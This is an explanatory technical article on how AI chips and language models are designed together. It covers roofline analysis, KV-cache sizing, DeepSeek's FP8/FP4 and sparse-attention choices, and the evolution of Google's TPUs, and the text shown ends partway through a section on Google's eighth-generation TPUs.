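# Hardware-software co-design in AI: its effect on the speed of progress, lock-in, forecasting, governance and safety tools

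## What does it mean to design chips and AI models together?

In AI, hardware-software co-design means designing the structure of a model and a chip to suit each other, instead of fixing one first and making the other fit. The chips are accelerators, which are processors specialized to do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Most AI developers buy theirs from Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for video games. Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon has Trainium, Huawei has Ascend and Meta has MTIA. These four companies train large models themselves or work closely with a laboratory that does, so they can plan the chip and the model together.

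Chips and AI models are designed together because a chip has a limited area of silicon and a limited supply of power, and its designers must divide both between arithmetic, memory traffic and links to other chips. That division largely determines which models run well on the chip.

### What a neural network needs from a chip

A large language model is stored as a set of matrices of learned numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one weight matrix after another. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with lighter steps in between. It estimates that training a frontier model takes about 10^25 multiply-and-add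 operations. Engineers count each multiplication or addition as one FLOP (floating-point operation) and rate chips by how many they can do per second (FLOP/s).

Matrix multiplication suits special hardware because it involves a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched. Doubling the sides of two square matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as the reason TPUs work as well as they do.

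Fetching the numbers is the harder part. The fast memory on the processor itself holds around a tenth of a gigabyte, far too little for a large model, so the weights sit in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between that memory and its arithmetic units. According to *Hardware*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, bandwidth is limited by the chip's geometry and by energy use. Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip while the wires to memory leave from its edge, so a chip with sides twice as long has four times the room for arithmetic but only twice the room for wires. In an older manufacturing process for which engineers published detailed figures, reading 64 bits from external memory took about as much energy as 500 multiplications of 32-bit numbers. The gap between arithmetic speed and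 memory bandwidth, which engineers call the memory wall, has widened over time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that from 2012 to 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold.

Large models also run across many chips, which must exchange activations over a network called the interconnect. This network is even slower than memory. How To Scale Your Model reports that a Google TPU v5p chip reads its own memory at about 2.5 terabytes per second (TB/s) and sends data along one axis of the network at about 0.1 TB/s.

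### GPUs, systolic arrays and the software on top

A GPU contains many small processors (128 on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer card), each of which runs threads in groups of 32. When one group is waiting for data, the processor switches to another. This design lets programmers use a GPU for almost any task that splits into parallel pieces.

A TPU has a systolic array at its centre, a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers on most generations. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid and then streams activations through it. Each cell multiplies the passing activation by its own weight, adds the result to a running sum from the neighbouring cell, and passes the sum on. One fetch from memory therefore serves a long row of multiplications, whereas the small processors of a GPU each fetch their own copy of the same data, as an article on the blog Computer Architecture Today explains. That comparison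 is dated, because Nvidia's GPUs have had tensor cores since 2017. These units multiply small tiles of a matrix in a single instruction, and on the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, they do 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as the ordinary units do 32-bit arithmetic.

The two designs still differ in how the chips connect. Each TPU links directly to its four or six nearest neighbours, so the wiring per chip stays constant and Google can join 8,960 TPU v5p chips into one pod. GPUs connect in groups of up to 256 H100s, where any chip can reach any other in one step, but the wiring costs more. Jouppi, Google's chief TPU architect, ranks the interconnect as the TPU's second key feature, after the systolic array. By Google's figures, it is 50 times faster than Ethernet and ten times cheaper.

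All of this hardware depends on kernels, low-level programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. Programmers write some kernels by hand, and others come from a compiler, software that turns model code into instructions for the chip. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes how XLA, the compiler for TPUs, analyses a whole program at once and fuses its operations together. A large share of AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.

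Number formats are the simplest example of co-design. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, FP16 in 16, and so on down to FP4. Halving the width halves the bytes that the chip must move and usually doubles its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, 4,500 trillion in FP8 and 9,000 trillion in FP4. But narrower formats are less precise. FP4 can express only 15 values, from −6 to 6, so the chip has to store a shared scale for each small block of numbers, and the developer has to check that the model still works.

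### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Running a trained model, called inference, has two phases with different bottlenecks. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. Thousands of tokens pass through each weight matrix together, and arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token must wait for the previous one to finish. For a single user, the chip therefore has to read all the weights from memory for each token, and it uses each weight only once. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, decode in the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

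Decode also has to read the KV cache. To produce each new token, a transformer uses two sets of numbers, keys and values, computed from the earlier tokens. The chip stores these so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time. The cache grows with the length of the text. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) calculate that Llama 2 7B, a small model with 13.4 GB of weights, has a 2.1 GB cache at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, longer than the model supports, the cache would be 68.7 GB, about five times the size of the weights.

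Many recent models are mixtures of experts (MoE). Part of each layer is split into many sub-networks called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This makes the model bigger with little extra arithmetic. But memory must hold all the experts, and each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. Because these messages are small and frequent, Ma and Patterson think the interconnect's delay now matters more for decode than its bandwidth.

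### The roofline model

A short formula ties these quantities together. A chip's speed on a task is at most the smaller of two numbers:

speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it reads. Plotted against arithmetic intensity, the formula gives a line that rises and then flattens, hence the name roofline. On the slope, memory bandwidth limits the speed and some of the arithmetic units are idle. The line flattens where arithmetic intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. For 16-bit numbers, that is about 295 operations per byte on an H100 and 240 on a TPU v5e.

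A hypothetical chip has a peak speed of 10 PFLOP/s (10^16 operations per second) in FP4 and a memory bandwidth of 5 TB/s. To run at its peak, it must perform 2,000 operations for every byte it reads. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and using it once involves one multiplication and one addition, which is 4 operations per byte. At that rate, the chip runs at 20 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.2% of its peak. To reach its peak, about 500 requests must share each read of the weights, so that each weight is used for 500 tokens every time it is read.

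A model of 400 billion such weights fills 200 GB. Reading it takes 40 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.08 milliseconds. One user would get 25 tokens a second. Serving 500 users together would take almost no extra time, so each of them would also get 25 tokens a second. This is why companies that serve models work hard to process requests in batches.

Storing the weights in a narrower format than the one used for the arithmetic reduces the number of requests that must share a read of the weights. In an exercise in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, 8-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic cut the number of tokens that must share a read on a TPU v5e from 240 to 120. Changing both formats together does not reduce the number. In FP8 the same chip would do half as many operations per second on weights twice as large, so it would still need 500 requests.

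The calculation leaves out the KV cache, which is a serious omission because requests can share the weights but each needs its own cache. Suppose every request on the invented chip has a 1 GB cache. Each additional request then adds 800 billion operations and a billion bytes to read, so the chip can't exceed 800 operations per byte, or 40% of its peak, however large the batch. With 500 requests it reaches about 29%, and the caches alone fill 500 GB, more than most accelerators hold. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), a paper on speeding up decode, reports more generally that when requests have separate caches, operations per byte approach a ceiling as the batch grows, and that longer texts lower this ceiling.

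Mixtures of experts are a second complication. If each token uses one expert in 32, giving every expert its 500 tokens takes about 16,000 simultaneous requests. The formula also leaves out the interconnect and assumes that chips reach their rated peak. How To Scale Your Model, which is Google's view of a competitor, estimates that Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach 80 to 85% of their peak, and TPUs closer to 95%.

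### The co-design loop

The roofline turns a vague wish for a faster chip into a specific one, such as more bandwidth per operation or a narrower number format. The co-design loop is the cycle that carries such wishes into silicon and back into models:

1. Engineers measure the workload: which operations today's models spend their time on, and whether arithmetic, memory or the network limits each one. They then guess what models will look like when the chip is ready.
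2. They specify the chip, settling the number of arithmetic units, the number formats, the memory and the links, and write the design out as a detailed circuit description.
3. They send the finished design to a manufacturer. This point is the tape-out, and later changes to the circuits are slow and expensive.
4. The manufacturer makes samples, the designers test and correct them, and mass production begins.
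5. Programmers write kernels and adapt the compiler, usually starting on simulators before the chip exists.
6. A laboratory trains its next model on the new chips, with sizes and formats that suit them, and engineers measure that model for the next chip.

Estimates of how long it takes to develop a chip vary with the stages they include. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months from the circuit description to the first working chips, which excludes the planning before and the mass production after. Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* puts the usual time to tape-out at three to four years, with more than 100 engineers, though Synopsys sells chip-design software and quotes the figure to show how much faster a customer was. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) says that hardware often reaches production two years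 after designers projected the workload. Two to three years from forecast to data centre seems a fair estimate. Companies are trying to shorten this, and OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out of its Jalapeño chip in nine months, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* finds that chip firms could probably also speed up the stages after tape-out if they spent more on them than now makes commercial sense.

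*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) notes that a new model can change what hardware has to do well within months, while a chip takes years to develop. Meta first optimised its MTIA 300 chip for ranking and recommendation, the company's main workload before generative AI took off, and then had to rework the design for language models, doubling the memory bandwidth between the MTIA 400 and the MTIA 450. Cerebras and Groq had a harder time because their chips relied entirely on fast on-chip memory, a plausible choice a decade ago, and they had to add external memory when language models outgrew it.

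Meta builds its chips from separate blocks that it can upgrade one at a time, and it says it can now ship a new chip about every six months. This lets it correct a wrong guess about future models sooner, but it still has to predict what those models will need when it designs each block.

### Three degrees of coupling

People use the word "co-design" for several practices, which differ in their potential gains and in how hard they are to undo.

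The loosest form of co-design is tuning software for an existing chip. Programmers write better kernels or a better compiler without changing the chip or the model. Ding and Shang had AI agents write kernels for the Qwen3-8B model on an Nvidia GB10, and its layers ran 1.075 times as fast as they did under SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Gains can be that small on a well-supported chip because others have already done most of the tuning, so there is more room for improvement on a new chip.

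A developer can also fit the model to an existing chip. Most current language models, for example, let several parts of the attention step share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. Llama 3 8B does this, and its cache at 128,000 tokens is 17.2 GB, a quarter the size of the cache for the similarly sized Llama 2 7B. Patel and Singh see this as a decision about memory bandwidth more than about modelling. Developers have to wait for the next training run to make such changes, and this approach favours ideas that happen to suit the chips already on sale, which researchers call the hardware lottery.

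The closest form of co-design is to develop the model and the chip at the same time, while the chip can still be changed. Ding and Shang tested part of this in simulation, running a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on an open GPU design. They scored each design by its worst result across several tasks, measured as a share of the clock cycles a reference design needed. The best new software on the unchanged chip reduced this to 0.934. Changing the chip along with the software, within the same area limit, reduced it to 0.428, a further gain of about 2.2 times. In a related simulation, using a larger tile to cut up matrices was slower on the original chip and became part of the best design only after the registers and cache had changed too, so a team working on the software alone would have rejected it. The size of the gain may not carry over to a commercial accelerator, because the model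 is tiny, the chip existed only in simulation, and some of the longer tasks were extrapolated from shorter ones. Ding and Shang also kept the model's structure fixed, which a company designing its next model alongside its next chip can change as well.

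## How does a chip shape the model built to run on it?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, has explained in unusual detail how it fits its models to its chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800 GPUs, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes two differences between the H800 and the H100: slower 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use, and slower links between the GPUs in a server, at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The export rules can therefore directly explain only the features of V3 that deal with communication. Indirectly, they also made any saving in chip time more valuable, because regulation limited DeepSeek to just over 2,000 GPUs on a network design that could have connected up to 16,384.

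DeepSeek ran ablations, which compare versions of a model with and without one feature, to check that each hardware-saving feature did not harm the model. Ablations at V3's full size would have cost too much, so the company tested each feature on small models, tuned it briefly at large scale, and then combined all the features in a single training run.

### Arithmetic precision

FP8 roughly doubles the H800's arithmetic speed, but Zhao and colleagues write that no developer of a large open model had used it for training before V3. One obstacle is that FP8 covers a narrow range of values, so DeepSeek gave each run of 128 activations, and each block of 128 by 128 weights, its own scale. These fine-grained scales slowed computation, because partial results had to move from the tensor cores to the GPU's ordinary units to be rescaled. The other obstacle is that the H800's tensor cores keep only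 13 binary digits of the fraction when they sum a batch of 32 products, and the lost digits can make the training of a large model unstable. DeepSeek therefore kept the running totals at higher precision. In ablations on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, FP8 training lost less than 0.25% in accuracy relative to 16-bit training.

FP8 training depends on the chip. Without fast FP8 units, it would save memory traffic but no arithmetic time.

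DeepSeek also dropped a number format it had designed, LogFMT, because of the chip. LogFMT spaces numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale and was meant to compress the activations that GPUs send each other. In tests on models with around 7 billion weights, training with the 8-bit version was more accurate than with standard FP8. But the H800 computes logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and converting to and from LogFMT could have added 50 to 100% overhead to the exchange, so V3 doesn't use it.

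DeepSeek-V4 uses FP4 for some of its weights. DeepSeek released the model in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which each token uses 49 billion, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which each token uses 13 billion. DeepSeek introduces FP4 only during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The base models are in FP8 throughout, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a guide from the company that hosts the model files. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the method for the experts' weights. The training program keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. At every step it rounds the weights to FP4, converts them to FP8 without further loss, and computes with them. It then updates the master copy as if the rounding had not happened. This way the model learns weights that still work after rounding.

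Storing the weights of V4's experts in FP4 instead of FP8 halves the memory and bandwidth they need. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply an FP4 number by an FP8 number no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips, which nobody has built yet, could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently, which would give V4's format a further advantage.

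The choice among the several kinds of FP4 also depended on the chips. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on the model that followed V4-Flash in September, DeepSeek says that other 4-bit formats were more accurate in its experiments. But it chose MXFP4, an open industry standard, for the part of the model that computes directly in FP4, so that the model would run on as many kinds of chip as possible.

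### Memory size and bandwidth

In the attention step of a transformer, the model compares each new token's query, a list of numbers, with the key of every earlier token. It then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to the better matches. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The KV cache stores the keys and values. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the cache takes 516 KB per token, even though groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 KB because it uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one list of 576 numbers per layer and caches only that list. The model learns the compression during training.

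Latent attention would also have helped on an H100 or a TPU, since the memory wall affects all of these chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the memory demands of language models grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. They tested both latent attention and FP8 on small models first, but published the accuracy loss only for FP8.

Multi-token prediction also addresses memory bandwidth, the bottleneck in decode. V3 has a small extra module that predicts one token ahead, and the full model checks that prediction while it produces the next token, so one pass over the weights can yield two tokens. The prediction is right 80 to 90% of the time, and each user gets text 1.8 times as fast, though total throughput falls slightly. Any chip that spends decode waiting for memory would benefit. The module can also be trained separately after the main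 model. DeepSeek did this for V4.1-Flash, keeping the main model's weights frozen.

Even with a smaller cache, ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), DeepSeek and academic co-authors presented a version they called hardware-aligned, which combines compressed summaries of the text with a finer selection of tokens and balances arithmetic against memory traffic. Models trained with it from the start matched or exceeded models with ordinary attention on general benchmarks and long texts, and ran substantially faster on texts of 64,000 tokens.

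DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, put a simpler kind of sparse attention into production. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was its only architectural change from the last version of V3.1. A small component called the lightning indexer scores all the earlier tokens in FP8, which takes little compute, and full attention is then applied only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. But the indexer still scans the whole text in every layer, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that on long texts this scan becomes a significant share of attention's compute. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that it takes up most of the decode time. Large batches would hide the delay, but the KV cache needs too much memory to allow them. The test server in that paper had room for only six requests of 128,000 tokens, or two of 195,000.

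V4 therefore compresses the text before searching it, and alternates between two kinds of layer:

- **Compressed sparse attention (CSA)** merges every four tokens into one cache entry, using weights that the model learns. An indexer then picks the best entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro. At a million tokens it searches 250,000 entries instead of a million.
- **Heavily compressed attention (HCA)** merges 128 tokens into one entry and skips the indexer. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough to consult all of them.

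Both kinds also see the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

### A KV cache, worked out

The published settings of V4-Pro are enough to calculate its cache. Each entry is one list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value. DeepSeek stores 448 of the numbers in FP8 and the other 64, which encode position, in a 16-bit format:

448 × 1 + 64 × 2 = 576 bytes per entry

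In a CSA layer, four tokens share an entry, so each token accounts for 144 bytes. The indexer also stores a separate key of 128 FP4 numbers for each entry, which adds 16 bytes per token, for a total of 160. In an HCA layer, 128 tokens share an entry, so each token accounts for 4.5 bytes. According to Hugging Face, the 61 layers begin with two HCA layers and then alternate, starting with CSA, which makes 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers.

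30 × 160 + 31 × 4.5 ≈ 4,940 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take up 4.9 GB, plus a few megabytes for the uncompressed recent tokens. DeepSeek compares V4 with a common design that stores eight sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long, in a 16-bit format. That design needs 4,096 bytes per layer for each token, or about 250 KB over 61 layers. V4-Pro's cache is 2.0% of that size, which matches the "approximately 2%" DeepSeek reports.

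In this calculation, the 50-fold saving is the product of three factors. Storing one list of 512 numbers per layer instead of 2,048 gives a factor of 4, the narrower formats give 1.8, and merging tokens gives about 7. None of the three requires a particular chip, because any processor can store fewer bytes.

DeepSeek reduced the cache again within months. V4.1-Flash has no HCA layers. Only four of its 40 layers write their own compressed entries, and almost all the others reuse them. The entries are stored in FP4, and the chip converts them to a wider format before computing with them, so it doesn't need FP4 arithmetic units. Each entry takes 356 bytes, including its scales and indexer key. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. Together they store 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token, which matches DeepSeek's figure exactly.

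The table below compares these models. The figures for Llama, Qwen and V3 come from Zhao and colleagues. The V4-Flash figure is calculated in the same way as the one for V4-Pro, using the 21 CSA and 20 HCA layers listed in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The last column shows each figure multiplied by a million, although Llama, Qwen and V3 do not accept texts that long.

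| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9 KB | 4.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.5 KB | 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

The workload influenced the latest reduction more than the chip did. AI agents read far more text than they write, and their providers keep the caches of long sessions for reuse. This is also why V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion weights per token when reading (prefill) and 16 billion when writing.

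### What V4's efficiency figures measure

DeepSeek calculates that, at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations to produce a token and 10% of its KV cache. V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. The operation figures are counts, not timings, and are converted to FP8 equivalents, so low-precision operations count for less. All these figures are for very long texts. On a short text, attention takes few operations, and V4-Pro probably needs more operations in total than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active weights against V3.2's 37 billion.

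It is harder to tell whether the compression harms quality, because *DeepSeek-V4* compares whole models, which also differ in training data, size and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into corrections of the weights). The base version of V4-Flash beats the much larger V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, including one for long texts (44.7 against 40.2), but does worse on a coding benchmark (56.8 against 63.9) and a mathematics one (57.4 against 60.5). Serious damage from compressed attention would most likely show up in the long-text score, so the result is mildly reassuring. However, V4-Pro does lose track of details in very long texts. In a test that hides eight similar passages in a text and asks for one of them, Hugging Face reports that accuracy stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at a million. Measuring how much of that fall comes from the compression would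 require a version of the same model with full attention.

### Communication between chips

Because V3 is a mixture of experts, it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and training it takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, takes 2,448 billion. This saving would help on any chip. The H800's slow links were, if anything, a reason not to build a mixture of experts, because each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back.

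Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this travel limits decode. In V3, a token's activations are a list of about 7,000 numbers, which goes to nine experts in each layer. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. If a chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends them through a 50 GB/s network card, the two trips take 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates two half-batches, so that one computes while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer. Over 61 layers that adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with 900 GB/s links, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second. Both speeds are theoretical ceilings, since they assume that computation never takes longer than communication.

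The H800 clearly did shape one feature of V3, the way it assigns tokens to experts. Data moves about four times as fast between the eight GPUs inside a server as it does between servers. Each token uses eight specialised experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the eight specialised experts were on eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek divided the 256 specialised experts into eight groups, put each group on one server, and limited each token to experts from at most four groups. Each token then crosses the slow network at most four times, and the fast links inside each server pass it to the right GPUs.

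This rule restricts the model's choice of experts to limit traffic between servers. A token may be sent to its ninth-best expert because the eighth-best is on a fifth server. Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on small models but give no figure for its effect on accuracy. DeepSeek dropped the rule in V4, after redesigning how it spreads work across the GPUs.

V4 also overlaps communication with computation better. DeepSeek wrote a single kernel that splits the experts into small waves. While the chip computes one wave, it fetches the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. On both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek measured ordinary inference running 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as with versions that do these steps separately. This is the loosest kind of tuning, since it doesn't change the model, and such software can make a restriction on the model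 unnecessary.

### Features that cost hardware time

Some of V4's new features increase the computing resources the model needs. In an ordinary transformer, a residual connection carries one list of numbers through the whole model, and each layer adds its output to that list. V4 uses four parallel lists instead, and each layer mixes them with weights that depend on the input. Earlier designs of this type became unstable in models with many layers, because repeated mixing could amplify the numbers. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), prevents this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1. DeepSeek adopted mHC to make the model more capable, but the extra lists take up memory and bandwidth, and even after much optimisation they add 6.7% to the time of a training stage.

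DeepSeek then changed the quality feature to suit the chip. For each token and layer, V4's original code for mHC moved the equivalent of 20 lists between memory and the processor. Merging the code into one kernel would have reduced this to 14. To reach the theoretical minimum of 10, DeepSeek had to alter the model. In V4.1-Flash, each layer uses mixing weights that the previous layer computed, so the chip can do everything in one pass over the data. DeepSeek found the loss in quality negligible. Of the 10 lists saved, 6 came from software alone and 4 from changing the model, an unusually clear split between the two kinds of gain.

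V4's other additions have little to do with the chip and are meant to make training faster or more stable. The Muon optimizer makes training converge faster. When the training error suddenly jumps, DeepSeek returns to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily uses a slightly older copy of the model to choose the experts, which makes each step about 20% slower. It also caps extreme values inside the experts. The company says these last two measures work but it doesn't yet understand why.

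### How much of the design did the chip decide?

The limit on expert routing is the only main feature of V3 and V4 that addresses the H800's particular weakness, and it lasted one generation. FP8 training needs a chip with fast FP8 units, which all of Nvidia's GPUs of that generation had. Latent attention, sparse attention, multi-token prediction and mixtures of experts would have helped on nearly any accelerator. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, uses V3.2's sparse attention in its GLM-5 models, according to *Multi-layer Indexer*. This is only weak evidence that sparse attention helps on nearly any accelerator, because Chinese laboratories face similar limits on the chips they can buy.

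A shortage of chips can still affect a design without determining any one feature. A company with 2,000 GPUs has more reason than one with 100,000 to spend months on an 8-bit training method that saves a fraction of the chip time. The ablations can't show this effect because they measure how much accuracy the model loses with a feature, not why the company developed it.

### What DeepSeek asks of chip makers

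DeepSeek buys its chips, so it can influence the next generation only by publishing requests. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek asked for tensor cores that add at higher precision and apply the scaling factors for small blocks of numbers themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, already supports formats with such factors. The DeepSeek team also wanted a separate processor for network traffic, because up to 20 of each H800's small processors handled only communication during training. It also requested direct links between CPUs and GPUs, memory stacked on top of the processor, and better detection of silent errors, which can corrupt a long training run unnoticed.

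*DeepSeek-V4* makes more modest requests for bandwidth. It calculates when a chip can do all its communication while it computes, so that communication adds no time. In V4-Pro, an expert performs 6 × 3,072 operations for each number in the list that represents a token, and moving the token takes 3 bytes per number, which gives 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one byte never has to wait for them, and DeepSeek advises chip makers not to spend silicon on links much faster than this requires.

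This is consistent with the 2025 paper, even though faster links raised the ceiling on decode 18-fold there. A B200 running at its peak of 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second would need links of about 730 GB/s. The 900 GB/s links in Nvidia's racks are fast enough, but a 50 GB/s network card is far too slow.

DeepSeek also asks for more power headroom, because a kernel that computes, reads memory and communicates at the same time can push a chip to its power limit and slow it down. Finally, it suggests replacing SwiGLU, the activation function in the models' experts, with one that takes less computation, because SwiGLU involves an exponential and a division that delay the matrix units. V4.1-Flash still uses SwiGLU.

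## How do Google and Amazon design chips with the labs that use them?

DeepSeek can publish requests and hope that a chip maker acts on them. Two other labs have a more direct channel to chip designers. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is part of Google, which designs the TPU. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is an Amazon customer, and its engineers advise the team that designs Amazon's Trainium chips. The TPU has the longer record, so it better shows how changes in workload lead to changes in chip design.

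### From search ranking to language models

Google began using its first TPU in 2015 for inference, running neural networks it had already trained to rank search results, read text in Street View pictures and sort photographs. Trained networks tolerate low precision, so the designers built a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers and left out almost everything else. They went from design to production in 15 months. In 2017, Jouppi and his colleagues at Google reported that the chip ran 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its day.

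The first TPU used ordinary memory that delivered 34 GB/s, and Google concluded that this bandwidth was limiting the chip's performance. The second TPU (2017) had high-bandwidth memory that delivered 600 GB/s. It was also designed for training, which was a new workload for TPUs. Training makes a huge number of tiny corrections to a model's weights, and 8-bit whole numbers are too coarse to express them. Google therefore added bfloat16, its own 16-bit format, which covers about the same range of values as FP32 with fewer digits. Because large models take too long to train on one chip, Google also linked the new chips into pods of 256.

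The next two generations mostly served larger training runs. Pods grew to 1,024 chips with the third TPU in 2018 and to 4,096 with the fourth in 2021. Google made a lighter version of the fourth, the v4i, for inference. In 2023 it reported that, by its own measurements, the TPU v4 was 5% to 87% faster than Nvidia's A100, depending on the task. Google has long run recommendation systems, which look up entries scattered across enormous tables. Its recent chips have a separate unit for these lookups, the SparseCore, because a grid of multipliers doesn't speed them up.

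Language models shaped Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, introduced in 2025. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes the chip's three jobs as pre-training, post-training and serving. Post-training was awkward because it needs different resources at the same time. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and a training step adjusts the weights. Generating answers, or decode, needs memory bandwidth, while adjusting weights needs arithmetic. Google used optical switches to divide an Ironwood pod into slices of different shapes, one for each job, all made of the same chip.

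Ironwood was also the first TPU with FP8 arithmetic. It has 4.5 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, Trillium, but its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, a shift that suits decode. The table shows how the balance between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed has changed over the years. The last column uses the roofline model to give the number of times the chip must use each weight it reads from memory to keep its multipliers busy, assuming the weights are stored in the format used for the arithmetic.

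| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth | Uses per weight needed for peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | 23 (8-bit) | 34 GB/s | 338 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 45 (16-bit) | 600 GB/s | 75 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 (16-bit) | 1,200 GB/s | 229 |
| Trillium | 2024 | 918 (16-bit) | 1,640 GB/s | 560 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 4,614 (FP8) | 7,370 GB/s | 313 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 12,600 (FP4) | 6,528 GB/s | 483 |
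| TPU 8i | 2026 | 10,100 (FP4) | 8,601 GB/s | 294 |

Unless designers intervene, arithmetic capacity grows faster than memory from one chip generation to the next, as it did from the second TPU to Trillium. Google has twice shifted the balance back toward memory, first with the second TPU, when memory was limiting performance, and again with Ironwood, when decode had become a major workload.

The software changes along with the chip. Google's XLA compiler handles most programs, but Gupta and Krishnan concede that it can't yet optimise some new ideas, such as unfamiliar kinds of attention or mixtures of experts. Google offers a language called Pallas for these cases. Researchers use it to write their own kernels and control which blocks of data move from external memory to the chip's fast memory, and when. A model designer at Google can therefore try an idea that suits the chip before the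 compiler supports it.

### Two chips for two jobs

In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for serving. Amin Vahdat, the company's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google foresaw several years ago that demand for inference would rise. He says the spread of AI agents then persuaded the company that one chip for both jobs was no longer the best choice.

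Google designed both chips with Google DeepMind. Vahdat traces three specifications to the needs of models:

- The fast on-chip memory of the 8i matches the size of the KV cache of reasoning models in production.
- The 8i's network layout serves the communication of reasoning models.
- The bandwidth of the network that joins 8t pods follows from the way Google splits the training of a trillion-weight model across chips.

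This is more than most chip makers disclose, but it is a company's account of its own product. Vahdat doesn't describe what DeepMind's researchers asked for or which alternatives they and the chip designers rejected.

The published figures do show two different bets. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list the peak speed and memory bandwidth of each chip, and dividing one by the other gives the point where the roofline flattens:

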